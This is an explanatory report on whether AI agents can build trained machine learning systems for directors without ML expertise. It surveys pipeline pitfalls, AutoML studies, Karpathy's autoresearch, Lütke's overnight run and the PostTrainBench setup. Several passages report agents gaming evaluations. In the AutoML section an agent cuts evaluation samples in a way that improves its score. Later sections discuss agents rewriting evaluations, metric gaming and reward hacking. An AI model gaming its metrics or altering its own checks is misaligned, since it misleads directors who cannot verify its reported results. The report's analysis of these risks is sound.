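# Can AI agents build trained machine learning systems when the person directing them is not an expert?

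## How a trained system is built and where human expertise enters

Machine learning is a way of making programs without writing out the rules they follow. A developer chooses a general form of program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure then changes the parameters until the program's outputs fit a set of examples or, through trial and error, earn a high score. The result is a trained system, such as a spam filter, a language model or a chess program. Specialists have usually built these systems, because the work takes programming skill and practical knowledge of the many ways training can go wrong.

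AI agents can now do much of the programming. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It writes and runs code, reads the results and decides what to do next. Given a folder of data and a request in ordinary language, it can produce a working model. The agent's director is the person who sets its goal, answers its questions and accepts or rejects its work. Experts normally apply their knowledge of machine learning through a long series of small decisions. Whether a director with little or no such knowledge can get a good model from an agent depends on what that knowledge contributes to those decisions.

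### From a goal to a tested model

Developers call the steps from a goal to a tested model a pipeline. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) describes an exploratory process in which developers keep returning to earlier steps. A dermatologist, for example, might have photographs of skin lesions collected over several years and want a model that sorts them into malignant and benign. This example comes from *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* by Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), an experiment on how fairly agent-built classifiers treat different skin tones.

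Her request doesn't say which errors matter most. A missed melanoma and a needless biopsy are both errors, and a developer has to decide how serious each one is relative to the other and choose a metric, a number for comparing models, that reflects this. Novices usually choose accuracy, the percentage of correct answers. If 5 lesions in 100 are malignant, a program that labels every lesion benign is 95% accurate but finds no cancer. *Democratisation of Usable Machine Learning in Computer Vision* (2019) calls this the accuracy paradox. An expert would look at both sensitivity (the share of malignant lesions that the model flags) and specificity (the share of benign lesions that it clears). *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models* (Yang, Suh and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 14 people who were building models without formal training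 in the field, and a survey of another 98. Many of them treated percentage accuracy as the only measure, and some invalid models went into use.

Next, somebody has to decide which photographs belong in the collection and whether their labels are right. Fitzpatrick17k, a public set of 16,577 clinical images, comes from two online atlases. In *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024) recount that two dermatologists checked 504 of the images and found 69.0% clearly diagnostic of the labelled disease and 3.4% mislabelled. In their own inspection, Abhishek and colleagues found pictures of plants and animals, and about 1,400 pairs of near-identical images, some with two different diagnoses. A novice trains on the collection as it stands. The experts whose pipelines Richter and colleagues used for comparison dropped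 images without a skin-tone label, and in two of three versions they also removed duplicates. The dermatologist has an advantage over most machine learning engineers at this step because she can recognise a wrong diagnosis.

Then the developer divides the data, usually into three parts: training data, from which the model learns; validation data, on which the developer compares versions; and test data, which nobody uses until the end. The test data provide the held-out test, which is valid only if its images are new to the model. A novice who splits the photographs at random can break this condition without noticing. HAM10000, another public collection, holds 10,015 images of only 7,470 lesions, because it often includes the same lesion at several angles or magnifications. The split in DermaMNIST, a popular benchmark that draws on HAM10000, did not account for this, and Abhishek and colleagues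 found 641 lesions with photographs in both the training and the test data. Splitting by lesion avoids this overlap, and splitting by patient is better still.

Developers call this kind of contamination leakage, and it has subtler forms. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) lists several, including choosing the input features before the split, adding altered copies of the data before the split, and judging many models on the same test data. Trained researchers make these mistakes too. The original Fitzpatrick17k experiments used the same images to pick the best version of a model and to report its score. The effect of a leak on a model's score is also hard to predict. After Abhishek and colleagues repaired DermaMNIST, a standard network's AUC (a measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) rose from 0.917 to 0.946, though the repair had also enlarged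 the training set and shrunk the test set. On a separate test set of 1,511 images, the same type of network reached 0.892.

An expert with a few thousand images would seldom train a neural network from scratch. They would usually fine-tune one, which means taking a network already trained on a large set of ordinary photographs and continuing its training on the lesion images. The expert pipelines in the melanoma experiment fine-tuned ResNet-18, a small standard image network, for 30 passes over the data. The non-experts in the study by Yang and colleagues mostly looked for a public script that solved a similar problem and adapted it without knowing the reasons behind its design. This approach fails when the new problem differs from the original in an important way.

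AI agents help most visibly with writing the code, where the novice's mistake is to assume that code is correct because it runs. Faulty training code often runs to the end and produces a somewhat worse model. For experiments at 224 × 224 pixels, for example, DermaMNIST's makers enlarged 28 × 28 thumbnails instead of shrinking the 600 × 450 originals. Nothing crashed, but the networks learned from blurred images.

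During training the developer chooses how far the parameters move at each step, how many passes to make over the data, and which saved version, or checkpoint, to keep. A network that trains too long begins to memorise its examples, and does worse on new images while still improving on the ones it trained on. A novice who watches only the training score therefore keeps the wrong checkpoint. In the melanoma experiment the expert pipelines selected checkpoints by weighing overall AUC against the gap in AUC between skin-tone groups, which is a decision about values as well as technique.

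Poor results need diagnosis, because bad labels, a bad setting, too little data and an idea that does not work can all produce similar symptoms. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), a guide to doing mathematics and machine learning research with AI agents, describes an agent that ran out of memory and concluded that its method did not scale. The cause was one needlessly large matrix. Once the agent replaced it, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline. A director without machine learning knowledge would have had little reason to doubt the agent's first explanation.

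The final evaluation applies the chosen model to the held-out test set, ideally once. An expert also asks whether the test images resemble those the model will meet in the clinic. If doctors tend to lay a ruler beside lesions that already worry them, a network can learn to recognise the ruler, and it will score well on photographs from the same source. Images from elsewhere help expose this shortcut, and Richter and colleagues tested on a separate collection of 656 images, balanced between light and dark skin. The last step is to judge whether the model is good enough for its purpose, and the typical mistake is to trust it too much. None of the non-experts Yang and colleagues interviewed doubted that their models were valid, and they trusted the results more than the consultants some of them had hired.

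The steps differ when a system learns by acting. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. For a program that learns to drive in a racing game, the game is the environment, which takes the place of the data set. The developer specifies the possible actions and the reward for each outcome, and training produces a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation. Designing the reward takes much of the expertise. A novice who rewards speed may get a car that circles a wide stretch of track at full throttle and never finishes. This is called reward hacking, which means that the program raises its score without achieving what the developer wanted the score to measure. The held-out test uses tracks that were not used in training. Because two training runs from different random starting points can produce very different results,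 an expert repeats the training several times before trusting a result.

### The channels through which expertise enters

A beginner can learn the order of these steps fairly quickly, but the decisions within them are harder. In *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments*, Detjen, Finster and colleagues (2026) gave 18 beginners, most with technical training, a tool that guides users through designing an experiment. Their overall plans improved, but their scores on a quiz about specific methodological choices did not improve significantly. The group was small, and because everyone worked without the tool first, practice may account for some of the gain.

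The term "non-expert" is loose. Yang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of expertise that go into a model: understanding of the problem, knowledge of the subject matter, engineering skill and machine learning knowledge. The people they call non-experts all understood their problems well, and most were trained software engineers. For judging what AI agents can do, what the director supplies is a more useful criterion than the director's qualifications. Non-expert direction here means direction by someone who supplies no machine learning knowledge, though they may supply knowledge of the problem. Applying this definition requires checking every channel through which machine learning knowledge can reach the agent.

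| Channel | How machine learning knowledge gets in |
|---|---|
| Choice of task and metric | Someone picks a problem that known methods can solve and a score that captures success |
| Prepared data | Someone has removed duplicates, corrected labels and split the images by patient |
| Starter code | A working training script settles the method and most of its settings |
| Harness | The software, instructions and tools around the language model contain rules of good practice |
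| Wording of the prompt | The request names a metric, a technique or a danger to avoid |
| Corrections during the run | The director spots a suspicious result and tells the agent to look again |
| Decision to accept | The director turns down a flawed model that the agent has reported as finished |

Some of the ways human expertise enters are easy to overlook. The harness from Zimmer and colleagues contains ten written rules, each a response to a failure they had seen. Two of these rules are to change exactly one thing per experiment and never to alter the test set. Anyone who installs the harness also benefits from that experience. Experts can also contribute by making repairs, as when Richter and colleagues had to patch one agent's harness by hand so that the agent's scripts would run. Corrections from the user matter because requests leave things out. *Position: Humans are Missing from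 AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a spiral in which an agent starts work on wrong guesses about unstated constraints, the user rejects the result and explains more, and new misunderstandings follow.

A doctor who cannot code and brings her own photographs fully meets the definition of a non-expert director. She still meets it if she says that a missed melanoma is far worse than a needless biopsy, because that is medical knowledge, even though it will shape the metric. She also meets it if she downloads a collection that specialists have already cleaned and split, but the result is then weaker evidence of what agents can do for non-experts, because the specialists did two of the harder steps for her.

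A programmer who has never trained a model also counts as a non-expert, but he can read an error message, notice that a script finished suspiciously fast and check whether a file contains what the agent reports. These skills are not machine learning knowledge, but they let him catch some of the faults an expert would, so his success does not show that the doctor would succeed. This matters because studies of "non-experts" often recruit people like him. Only one of the 98 people in the survey by Yang and colleagues had no programming skill.

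A run does not count as directed by a non-expert if an expert wrote the prompt, even if the expert never intervenes afterward. A few words can give the agent important expert guidance. Richter and colleagues wrote their melanoma request in four versions, the plainest in a doctor's everyday language. The most technical version added only a few lines, which named the fairness metric and suggested interventions such as giving some groups more weight in training. An expert can just as briefly tell the agent to split the data by patient and leave the test images alone. The agent then appears to work independently, although a human made decisions before the run that a novice would have missed.

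The hardest case to classify is a novice who uses a harness built by experts. The novice supplies no machine learning knowledge, so by the definition the direction is non-expert. But the success belongs to the language model and the harness together. It supports the claim that a novice with this product can get a trained system, but not that the language model supplied all the expertise. Requiring a complete absence of human expertise would be pointless, since language models themselves learned from what experts wrote. A workable distinction is between general and task-specific help. A harness can count as part of the AI if its makers fixed it before they knew the task, but adjusting it until it handles skin lesions well, for example, counts as expert help.

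### Why autonomy scales do not settle the matter

Researchers have published several scales for how independently AI works, but a high level of independence does not necessarily mean that a non-expert can direct the work. *The Agentic Researcher* defines five levels. At level 0, the researcher uses no AI. At level 1, the AI is a consultant that answers questions, and at level 2 it is a typist that produces code or text without running it. At level 3, a coding agent carries out whole tasks, while the human reviews each output and assigns the next task. At level 4, the agent runs its own loop of experiments under a research plan for hours or days, while the human steers and audits.

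Each step up this scale reduces what the human does, but the scale doesn't measure what the human knows. In one level 4 session that Zimmer and colleagues report, an agent worked for over twenty hours without intervention on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a language model's parameters in training. The researchers did almost nothing during the run, but they had already contributed a lot by providing the question, an established codebase for comparing optimisers, and the harness with its ten rules. The doctor could also work at level 4, by handing over her photographs and coming back the next day, or at level 3, by answering the agent's questions all afternoon and approving output that she cannot read.

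Other scales have the same gap. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) surveys such scales and sorts them by the agent's performance on tasks, the agent's role and the user's role, but not by the user's knowledge. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) states that its six levels "describe the degree of human intervention" and do not by themselves measure intelligence or scientific merit. A report of a successful run should therefore record both how much the human did and what the human knew.

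### What AutoML already allowed

Non-experts could build trained systems before there were AI agents. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that tries many combinations of data preparation, model type and settings, and keeps the one that scores best. One tool, TPOT, uses a genetic algorithm to search for better pipelines. Commercial services offer this kind of search through a web page. In *Automated deep learning design for medical image classification by health-care professionals* (Faes, Wagner and colleagues, 2019), clinicians with no experience of coding or deep learning used Google's service to train models on five public image sets. The models that chose between two classes reached sensitivities of 73.3% to 97.0% on held-back images from the same sources. The clinicians also tested the skin lesion model, which was trained on part of HAM10000, on images from a library in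 Edinburgh. Its sensitivity on those images was 49%, and only 52% of its positive calls were right. More recently, *Code-Free Automated Machine Learning for Referable Glaucoma Classification From Retinal Fundus Photographs* reports 92.5% precision and recall for a model whose makers wrote no machine learning code, again on images from the same source as the training data.

These tools automate the middle of the pipeline. The user still supplies labelled data and a type of task the tool supports, and makes some of the technical decisions. *Automated machine learning model for fundus image classification by health-care professionals* describes models built by one ophthalmologist without coding experience, who still set the 80/10/10 split into training, validation and test images manually. Yao, Zhang and Huang (2025) point out in *Evaluation of large language model-driven AutoML in data and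 model management* that early attempts to use a language model as an interface to AutoML were circular, because users had to know terms such as "model selection" and "evaluation metric" before they could ask for help with them. In their test of a conversational version, 14 of 15 participants got more accurate models than with a programming notebook and an AutoML library. However, the participants included engineers and data scientists, and the researchers had chosen the tasks and curated the data.

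An agent that writes open-ended code can work on every step from the raw files to the report because it isn't limited to a fixed set of operations. It can search the dermatologist's folder for duplicates, split the data by patient, build a simulator for a reinforcement learning task, or read an error and try another approach. It can also rewrite the evaluation, whereas an AutoML service normally protects its score from interference by the user. Zimmer and colleagues saw an agent reduce the number of evaluation samples to save time, which happened to improve its results.

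### Building and research

Other people have already classified skin lesions, textbooks describe the methods, and the dermatologist can use a well-made test to find out whether her model works. Machine learning researchers look for something nobody yet knows, such as a training procedure that beats the existing ones or an explanation of why one fails. Zimmer and colleagues write that the objective in research rarely stays fixed from the outset. Researchers have to choose which questions to ask and which experiments to run, and decide what to do when a result surprises them.

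The two kinds of work share most of their daily operations, which is why people confuse them. The twenty-hour session on optimisers consisted of writing code, training networks and comparing scores, as the melanoma project would. It ended with a variant that lowered the language model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 5% against a strong baseline. Whether that was a discovery depended on whether the variant was new and whether the result would hold more widely. Several groups had published similar ideas at about the same time, and the researchers wrote that they could not guarantee that the agent's combination was new, or draw firm conclusions from one architecture and one data set.

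*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open language model for mathematics and search, similarly rates AI's autonomy in research and development by task. At level 4, AI plans and executes work within objectives that humans set, and at level 5 it also identifies the objectives. Operational tasks such as running experiments and deploying models reach level 4. The design of model architectures and learning algorithms is at level 2 and never rises above level 3. These ratings come from one report and may soon be out of date. By these ratings, the dermatologist's project, which needs no new architecture or algorithm, falls within the work that AI already does most independently.

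## Cases in which non-experts directed the AI

Few documented projects were directed by a non-expert like the dermatologist. The best-known cases involved more machine learning knowledge than their publicity suggests. In some, experts shaped the prompts. In others, the person directing the AI was an experienced programmer or started from code that a specialist had already tuned.

### Students and the pregnancy data

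In February 2026 the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) announced that a master's student, Reuben Sarwal, and a high school student, Victor Tarca, had built models for predicting premature birth with the help of AI. Writing for the university in *AI Bots Accurately Analyze Big Data Set to Predict Preterm Birth*, Gadye (2026) says the students had working code in minutes, while experienced programmers would have needed hours or days.

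The students are the first two authors on the study behind the announcement, *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research* (Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues, 2026). The study used data from three DREAM challenges, open competitions in which teams train models on shared biomedical data and the organisers score the predictions on held-back data. Two of the study's four tasks were to estimate how far a pregnancy had progressed, one from gene activity in the mother's blood and one from methylation (a chemical marking of DNA) in the placenta. The other two were to predict preterm birth (before 37 weeks) and early preterm birth from the bacteria in vaginal samples.

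The researchers gave eight language models a description of each task and asked for one program in R and one in Python. The models worked as chatbots, not as agents. Each wrote about a page of code per task, the researchers ran it, and any error ended the attempt. OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 4o, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 each completed at least one task, and together they succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts in R and 7 of 16 in Python. The other four models never produced a working program, so 21 of the 64 attempts succeeded overall.

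Some of the failed programs called software packages that do not exist or looked for variables missing from the data. An agent would have seen the error message and could have tried again. The four successful models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the success rate is a poor guide to what agents could do by the time the paper appeared. The scores of the programs that ran are more informative.

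| Task | Measure | Best AI-written program | Median team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of pregnancy, from blood | Error in weeks (lower is better) | 5.42 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Stage of pregnancy, from placenta | Error in weeks (lower is better) | 1.12 | 2.5 | 1.24 |
| Preterm birth | AUC (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Early preterm birth | AUC (higher is better) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

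On the placental task, the best AI-written program beat every human team. It used ridge regression, a standard way to fit a simple formula to data with far more measurements than samples (here, about 350,000 measurements per placenta). The winning human team did slightly worse with a more elaborate model built in several stages.

On the other three tasks, the best program was roughly level with the median team. According to the abstract, it matched or exceeded the median on all four tasks, but the figures show that it fell slightly short on two. More importantly, an AUC of 0.57 is little better than guessing, and no doctor could use such a model to decide who needs closer care. Live Science's *AI-written code can beat humans at biomedical analysis, some studies find* credited the students with "very accurate code". The code for preterm birth was good, but its predictions were poor, as were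 those of the median human team.

Both the human teams and the AI had advantages in the comparison. On three tasks the teams could use extra data or feedback from the test set, and they could usually submit several attempts. The AI's reported results come from the best of several programs, which the researchers picked after seeing the test scores. When the researchers gave o3-mini-high the same prompts three more times, it completed the same share of tasks, but the accuracy of its models varied.

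Much of the machine learning knowledge was in the prompts, which specified the type and source of the data, the number of features, the outcome to predict, the division into training and test data, and the metric. Gadye describes the prompt as "short but highly specialized". The paper credits its methodology to five researchers, who did not include the students. Two of them, Marina Sirota and Adi Tarca, had led or co-led the original challenges. The team installed the necessary software beforehand, and two authors with programming expertise scored the output. The students ran the experiments and helped write the paper.

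This was expert direction, judging by what the people in charge supplied. The study does show that supervised beginners can quickly turn a well-specified prompt into a working model. Gadye reports that the project took six months from start to paper submission, whereas compiling and publishing the results of the microbiome challenge took nearly two years. But the later project reused that challenge's data, questions and scoring, so AI doesn't account for the whole difference.

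### Fifteen users of a conversational tool

Yao and colleagues' test of conversational AutoML comes closer to non-expert direction, because participants described what they wanted in ordinary language. Of the 15 participants, four were students, four were engineers, four were AI algorithm engineers, one was a data scientist, one was an educator and one had another occupation. Eleven knew Python, and four called themselves beginners.

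Each participant did two tasks, sorting photographs into ten categories and labeling sentences as positive or negative, once with the conversational tool and once with the programming notebook. The limit was 30 minutes for each task. For the image task, 14 of the 15 participants finished with the tool and 11 with the notebook. For the text task, all 15 finished with the tool and 10 with the notebook. The image task took an average of 8.5 minutes with the tool and 17.3 with the notebook, and the text task took 7.2 and 15.8 minutes, respectively. One business analyst spent 18 minutes in the notebook trying and failing to load and resize images. With the tool, the analyst typed a single sentence about sorting product images into categories and had a working classifier in six minutes.

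Behind the chat window, five language model modules worked in a fixed order to identify the type of data, prepare it, pick an existing model, assemble the code and adjust the settings. The result is less impressive than it sounds because of the existing models. For text, the default was a small language model already fine-tuned on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which also supplied the test sentences. For images, the default was ResNet-50, whose standard version was trained on ImageNet, and the test photographs also came from ImageNet. A participant could therefore succeed by receiving a model that could already do the task. This is useful in practice, but it leaves out most of the pipeline that a dermatologist with her own photographs would need.

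The figures are also inconsistent. Yao and colleagues write that the tool eliminated syntax errors, yet they report 2.1 of them per session. They also give 93.34% as both the tool's accuracy and the percentage of participants whose accuracy improved. A gain is plausible, since a chat window is easier to use than a notebook, but its reported size deserves little weight. Four beginners are also too few to support a separate conclusion about beginners.

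Two failures followed requests that only someone with technical knowledge would have made. One user asked for focal loss, a training formula that gives more weight to hard examples and is designed for data in which one class is rare. The tool could not produce it. A melanoma classifier has such a rare class, but a doctor would not know to ask for focal loss. Another user asked for a particular series of image alterations, and the tool applied the first and replaced the rest with a simpler standard scheme.

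The researchers chose the tasks, curated the data, and gave participants a 15-minute orientation. For the conversational tool, the orientation covered how to phrase requests and which prompting strategies work.

### A framework for scientists outside AI

*From Intent to AI Pipelines* (Ali, Galasso-Carbonnel and Sahraoui, 2026) presents Domain-Driven Adaptable AI Pipelines (DDAP), a framework that asks questions of users who may not know what to tell an AI. It leads a scientist through four fixed stages: defining the problem, describing the available computers, designing the pipeline and writing the code. At each stage, a language model with instructions for that stage replies with either another question for the user or a finished document. Control software checks which kind of reply it is and passes finished documents on to later stages.

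The instructions contain the expertise. In the second stage, for example, the model plays an expert in AI architecture and has to ask, in order, about the researcher's experience with computing, where the training should run, and what hardware and operating system are available. Guardrails, or rules that keep the conversation on course, stop it from skipping a topic. The framework also adapts its vocabulary to the researcher's field, so a medical researcher who wants to classify tumours on MRI scans gets questions in clinical terms, and an agricultural researcher gets questions about crops.

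This design addresses the problem of incomplete requests. However, DDAP generates the pipeline in a single pass, so it lacks some of the advantages of an agent that improves its work through repeated experiments. A bad choice in the first stage can therefore end up in the code unless the scientist notices it.

Ali and colleagues compared models from DDAP with expert-developed models on data from business, biology and health science. DDAP was competitive on several tasks and did worse on others, especially text clustering (grouping documents by similarity). Clustering has no correct labels to score against, so it depends more on the judgement of whoever sets it up. A comparison of finished models can't show whether a biologist with no training in machine learning would have given the answers that led to them. DDAP's built-in help counts as part of the AI because the same stages and guardrails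 apply to every project.

### Autoresearch

None of these three systems ran experiments and learned from the results. An agent that does so became widely known in March 2026, when Andrej Karpathy, a machine learning researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, released a small project called autoresearch. Tan, in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, describes its three main files. One prepares the data and never changes. Another holds about 630 lines of code that define and train a small language model, and the agent may edit it freely. The third is a page of instructions in plain English, which the human writes. The agent then repeats the following steps:

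1. It looks at the record of earlier experiments and chooses a change to try.
2. It edits the training code.
3. It trains the language model for exactly five minutes.
4. It measures how well the model predicts text that was not in the training data, and compares the score with the best so far.
5. It keeps the change if the score has improved, discards it if not, and starts again.

Limiting each experiment to five minutes allows about 12 an hour, or roughly 100 in a night. The limit keeps the experiments comparable, but it also favours changes that help a model learn fast on one particular machine. For instance, the agent kept a change that halved the amount of text the model processes before each update, so that more updates fit into the five minutes.

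In one run that Tan reproduces, the agent tried 83 changes and kept 15. In a longer, two-day run, it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements (Fortune, 2026). *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* (Schmid, 2026) reports that together these improvements cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, an 11% saving on code that Karpathy had already tuned by hand. Some of the improvements corrected oversights, such as a component that lacked a scaling factor and another that lacked regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its examples.

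The agent found the improvements on a network with 12 layers, but they also worked on one with 24, which is good evidence that they were not merely flukes of the smaller model. Individual gains were less reliable. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha notes that some of them did not appear again in the next session, and quotes Karpathy's comment that "these things are fragile". Hundreds of comparisons on the same validation data will turn up some changes that scored well by luck. In the online discussion *Any human endeavor that can be objectively verified*, a commenter who appears to be Karpathy also concedes that many of the changes only adjusted existing settings.

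Karpathy is among the best-known specialists in the field, so his own runs are not a case of non-expert direction, but they matter here because he made the project freely available. Anyone who installs it receives a good training script, a sound metric, an evaluation that the agent is not supposed to change, and a loop that needs no decisions from the user. The project's documentation, which a fork on GitHub reproduces, also contains tuning advice for smaller computers. It suggests reducing the depth setting, for example from 8 to 4, simplifying the pattern of attention (the mechanism by which the model relates words to one another), and using much smaller batches. It then recommends pasting the guide into a coding agent, which lets users pass on expert advice without having to understand it.

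### Lütke's overnight run

Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, tried autoresearch within days of its release. He is an experienced programmer but not a machine learning researcher. Willison (2026) notes that he created Liquid, Shopify's template software, in 2005 and later used a variant of autoresearch to find dozens of ways to speed it up.

According to Schmid, Lütke told an agent to read Karpathy's repository, build a version of it for his own project and take the training data from that project's GitHub page, then went to bed. After eight hours and 37 experiments, he had a model with 0.8 billion parameters that scored 19% higher than his previous model, which was twice the size. He repeated the process with a reranker, a model that puts search results in order, and beat the baseline for that too. Lütke announced the gain in a post on X. Fortune describes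 the data as internal to the company, while Schmid identifies the project as QMD, an open-source search tool.

QMD uses a small language model for query expansion, which turns a short search such as "auth config" into fuller phrases such as "how to configure authentication settings". Much of the work of training such a model was already done. Lütke's account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists several trained versions from January 2026. One of his earlier training scripts, also there, names a data set and sets aside a tenth of it for evaluation.

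GitCode's *QMD Query Expansion Fine-Tuning*, a May 2026 copy of the project's documentation, gives the training recipe, though some of it may have changed since the overnight run. The base model is the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. It is trained with five passes over about 2,290 examples using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original network unchanged. A full training run takes about 45 minutes on a rented processor and costs about $1.50. A program then scores the model's answers to 31 test queries by fixed rules.

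So the agent did not have to invent the task, collect examples or decide what a good answer looks like. But it had to adapt Karpathy's loop to a different kind of training, and it chose and ran the experiments while Lütke slept. The code it started from was not necessarily a specialist's work. The project's history, as recorded on GitCode, lists Anthropic's Claude as co-author of an earlier change that added training data and evaluation scripts, so a programmer working with AI seems to have produced at least part of that code.

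The 19% is harder to interpret because the same entry in the project's history gives an earlier version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model an average score of 91.7%, and a score 19% higher would exceed 100%. Lütke's figure presumably refers to a different scale, a different set of queries or a weaker baseline. The Hugging Face account also lists a 0.8-billion-parameter model built on Qwen3.5, a newer family than the Qwen3 used for the earlier models. If that is the model from the overnight run, part of the gain may have come from the newer base, whoever chose it.

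The scoring rules in the May documentation raise another doubt because they do not check whether the expanded query finds better documents. They award points for the right format, variety, suitable length and keeping the names that appear in the query. If the agent was working to rules like these, it could have raised the score without improving the search results. Schmid warns more generally that the method "looks better on paper and fails in production" when a model can game the metric, and also cautions that neither Karpathy's run nor Lütke's is a controlled study.

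Even so, Lütke's run differs from the pregnancy study in that, by Schmid's account, Lütke's request named no technique and nobody corrected the agent during the night. The expert help that is easiest to identify is Karpathy's loop, which he had written for a different task.

### Hobbyists and trial-and-error learning

Other people posted accounts of their own autoresearch runs. The New Guard describes 94 experiments on a laptop, in which the agent discovered that its analysis was statistically meaningless. Near the end, it found a change that, according to the post, helped more than the previous 60 experiments combined. If the account is accurate, a director who knew no statistics would have had no reason to question the earlier results, and the agent's own check saved the run. We can't infer from this one case how many other agents missed similar mistakes.

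*I Trained a Model Using Karpathy's Autoresearch*, by whenibuild, reports a 64% improvement after 22 experiments and concludes that manual work and machine learning expertise are no longer limits. This figure and Karpathy's 11% don't measure the same thing, and the size of a gain depends on the starting point. Karpathy began with settings he had tuned for his own hardware. Settings that suit a fast processor can work poorly on a slow one, and an agent can then make large gains just by correcting them. The post also recommends one of Karpathy's earlier teaching projects, which suggests that whenibuild has some acquaintance with the field. Both posts are anecdotes, and people whose runs achieved nothing have less reason to write about them.

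Reinforcement learning is harder for an amateur to direct, because the reward determines what the program learns. A small example from Lütke's project, dating from before the overnight run, is a script on his Hugging Face account that trains a query-expansion model with GRPO. In this reinforcement learning method, a language model writes several answers to the same request and learns to favour those that score higher than the rest. In Lütke's script, the reward is a set of written rules.

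A reward like this has to close many loopholes. In the later version of the rules, an answer gets zero if any line lacks a valid label, and it loses points for merely echoing the query. By May the project had moved reinforcement learning to a folder of optional experiments and relied on ordinary fine-tuning, which scored 92.0%. A compressed version of the earlier model, trained with GRPO, had scored 91.7%. Both scores are too close to the maximum to show which method was better, but they give no sign that reinforcement learning was worth the extra trouble.

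A hobbyist who asks an agent to train a game player or a simulated racing driver faces the same difficulty, but the failures are easier to see. If the car circles a wide bend forever, anyone watching can tell that the reward was wrong, so lack of expertise may matter less for spotting the error than it does with search queries. A video of a car driving well is still weak evidence, because it omits the failed runs and the agent may have downloaded a standard environment in which specialists had already defined the actions and the reward. Such an anecdote becomes informative when its author publishes the original prompt, the reward, the number of failed runs and the results on tracks the program had not seen.

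### How well each case excludes hidden expertise

The table orders the cases by how easily expert knowledge could have reached the AI unnoticed, from least to most easily.

| Case | Who directed | Help from other sources | How the result was checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lütke's overnight run | An experienced programmer | Karpathy's loop; the project's existing data, scripts and scoring | A score that Lütke reported himself |
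| Conversational AutoML | 15 users, four of them beginners in Python | Chosen tasks, balanced data, ready-trained models, an orientation | The researchers' own test cases |
| Hobbyist autoresearch runs | Enthusiasts of uncertain background | Karpathy's training code, metric and tuning advice | Scores that the hobbyists reported themselves |
| DDAP | Meant for scientists outside AI | Fixed stages, prescribed questions, guardrails | Comparison with expert-built models |
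| Pregnancy data | Students with senior scientists | Prompts that set the split and the metric; prepared data | Test data from the original competitions |
| Karpathy's autoresearch | A leading specialist | His own well-tuned code | Transfer to a larger network |

The order of the top cases is debatable. Lütke comes first because he chose his own problem and no researcher had arranged it to suit the tool. Someone who cares more about programming skill than machine learning knowledge would put the AutoML study first, because it included people who could barely program and compared two ways of working. DDAP would rank higher if people outside AI used it unaided, since it gives the same help on every project. Its published comparison rates models and doesn't show how much the user has to know.

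The cases near the top have the weakest measurements. Lütke's 19% has no clear baseline, and some of the AutoML participants may have received a model that had already been exposed to the answers. The pregnancy study used real held-out data and published its code, but its prompts already included several decisions that an expert would have to make. Its best result can therefore show that a language model wrote an excellent program for a well-defined problem, but not that a novice could have defined the problem. Lütke's run comes closer to showing that, but unlike the dermatologist, he could read the agent's code and would have recognised a broken script in the morning.

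## Agents that train models without human help during the run

Nobody could correct Lütke's agent while he slept. Researchers have recreated this situation in controlled tests, in which they give an agent a task, forbid it to ask questions, and score the model it has produced when the time is up. These tests don't involve non-experts, but the results still bear on what a non-expert could achieve. Because nobody contributes expertise during the run, a dermatologist could expect the same result as a professor of computer science if both sent the same request to the same agent.

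An agent that trains a model unattended gets no machine learning knowledge from corrections during the run or from a person deciding whether to accept the result. It still relies on expert knowledge, because experts chose the task and the metric, wrote the prompt and built the harness. An unattended run therefore shows how much of the pipeline an agent can manage once somebody has set the problem up well, but it doesn't count as non-expert direction.

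### How PostTrainBench works

A language model begins as a base model, which can only continue text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions or do certain tasks well, which is called post-training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can post-train a model on their own.

Each run pairs one base model with one benchmark, a standard test with fixed scoring. There are seven benchmarks and four base models, which makes 28 combinations. The models are Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and the last number in each name is its size in billions of parameters. For each combination, the agent has ten hours, an internet connection and one Nvidia H100, a powerful processor (GPU) for training and running AI models. It has to find its own training data, choose a method and write the training code.

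The prompt gives the agent "complete freedom" in its approach and tells it never to ask for feedback. It also forbids the agent from training on the benchmark's questions or answers, changing the evaluation script, or starting from any model other than the one it received. Another language model inspects the code afterward, and a run that breaks the rules on data or models gets the untrained model's score.

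Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the test as allowing no predefined strategy, starter code or human interaction. That is accurate for the training itself, but the agent gets some expert help that a novice with only a vague wish for a better chatbot would not have. The prompt specifies the model and the benchmark and includes a warning against contaminating the training data. The standard software libraries are already installed, and a ready-made script measures the score.

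The script also means that the final test isn't strictly held out, because it runs the actual target benchmark and the agent may use it as often as it likes to compare versions of its model. An agent that keeps the version with the best score will tend to look slightly better than it is, even if it never trains on a test question.

In one example from Rank and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The agent tried the base model on 20 problems, and the model solved none. The agent then searched the web for programming exercises and wrote a training script, which included a filter to remove exercises containing any of more than 70 functions from the test.

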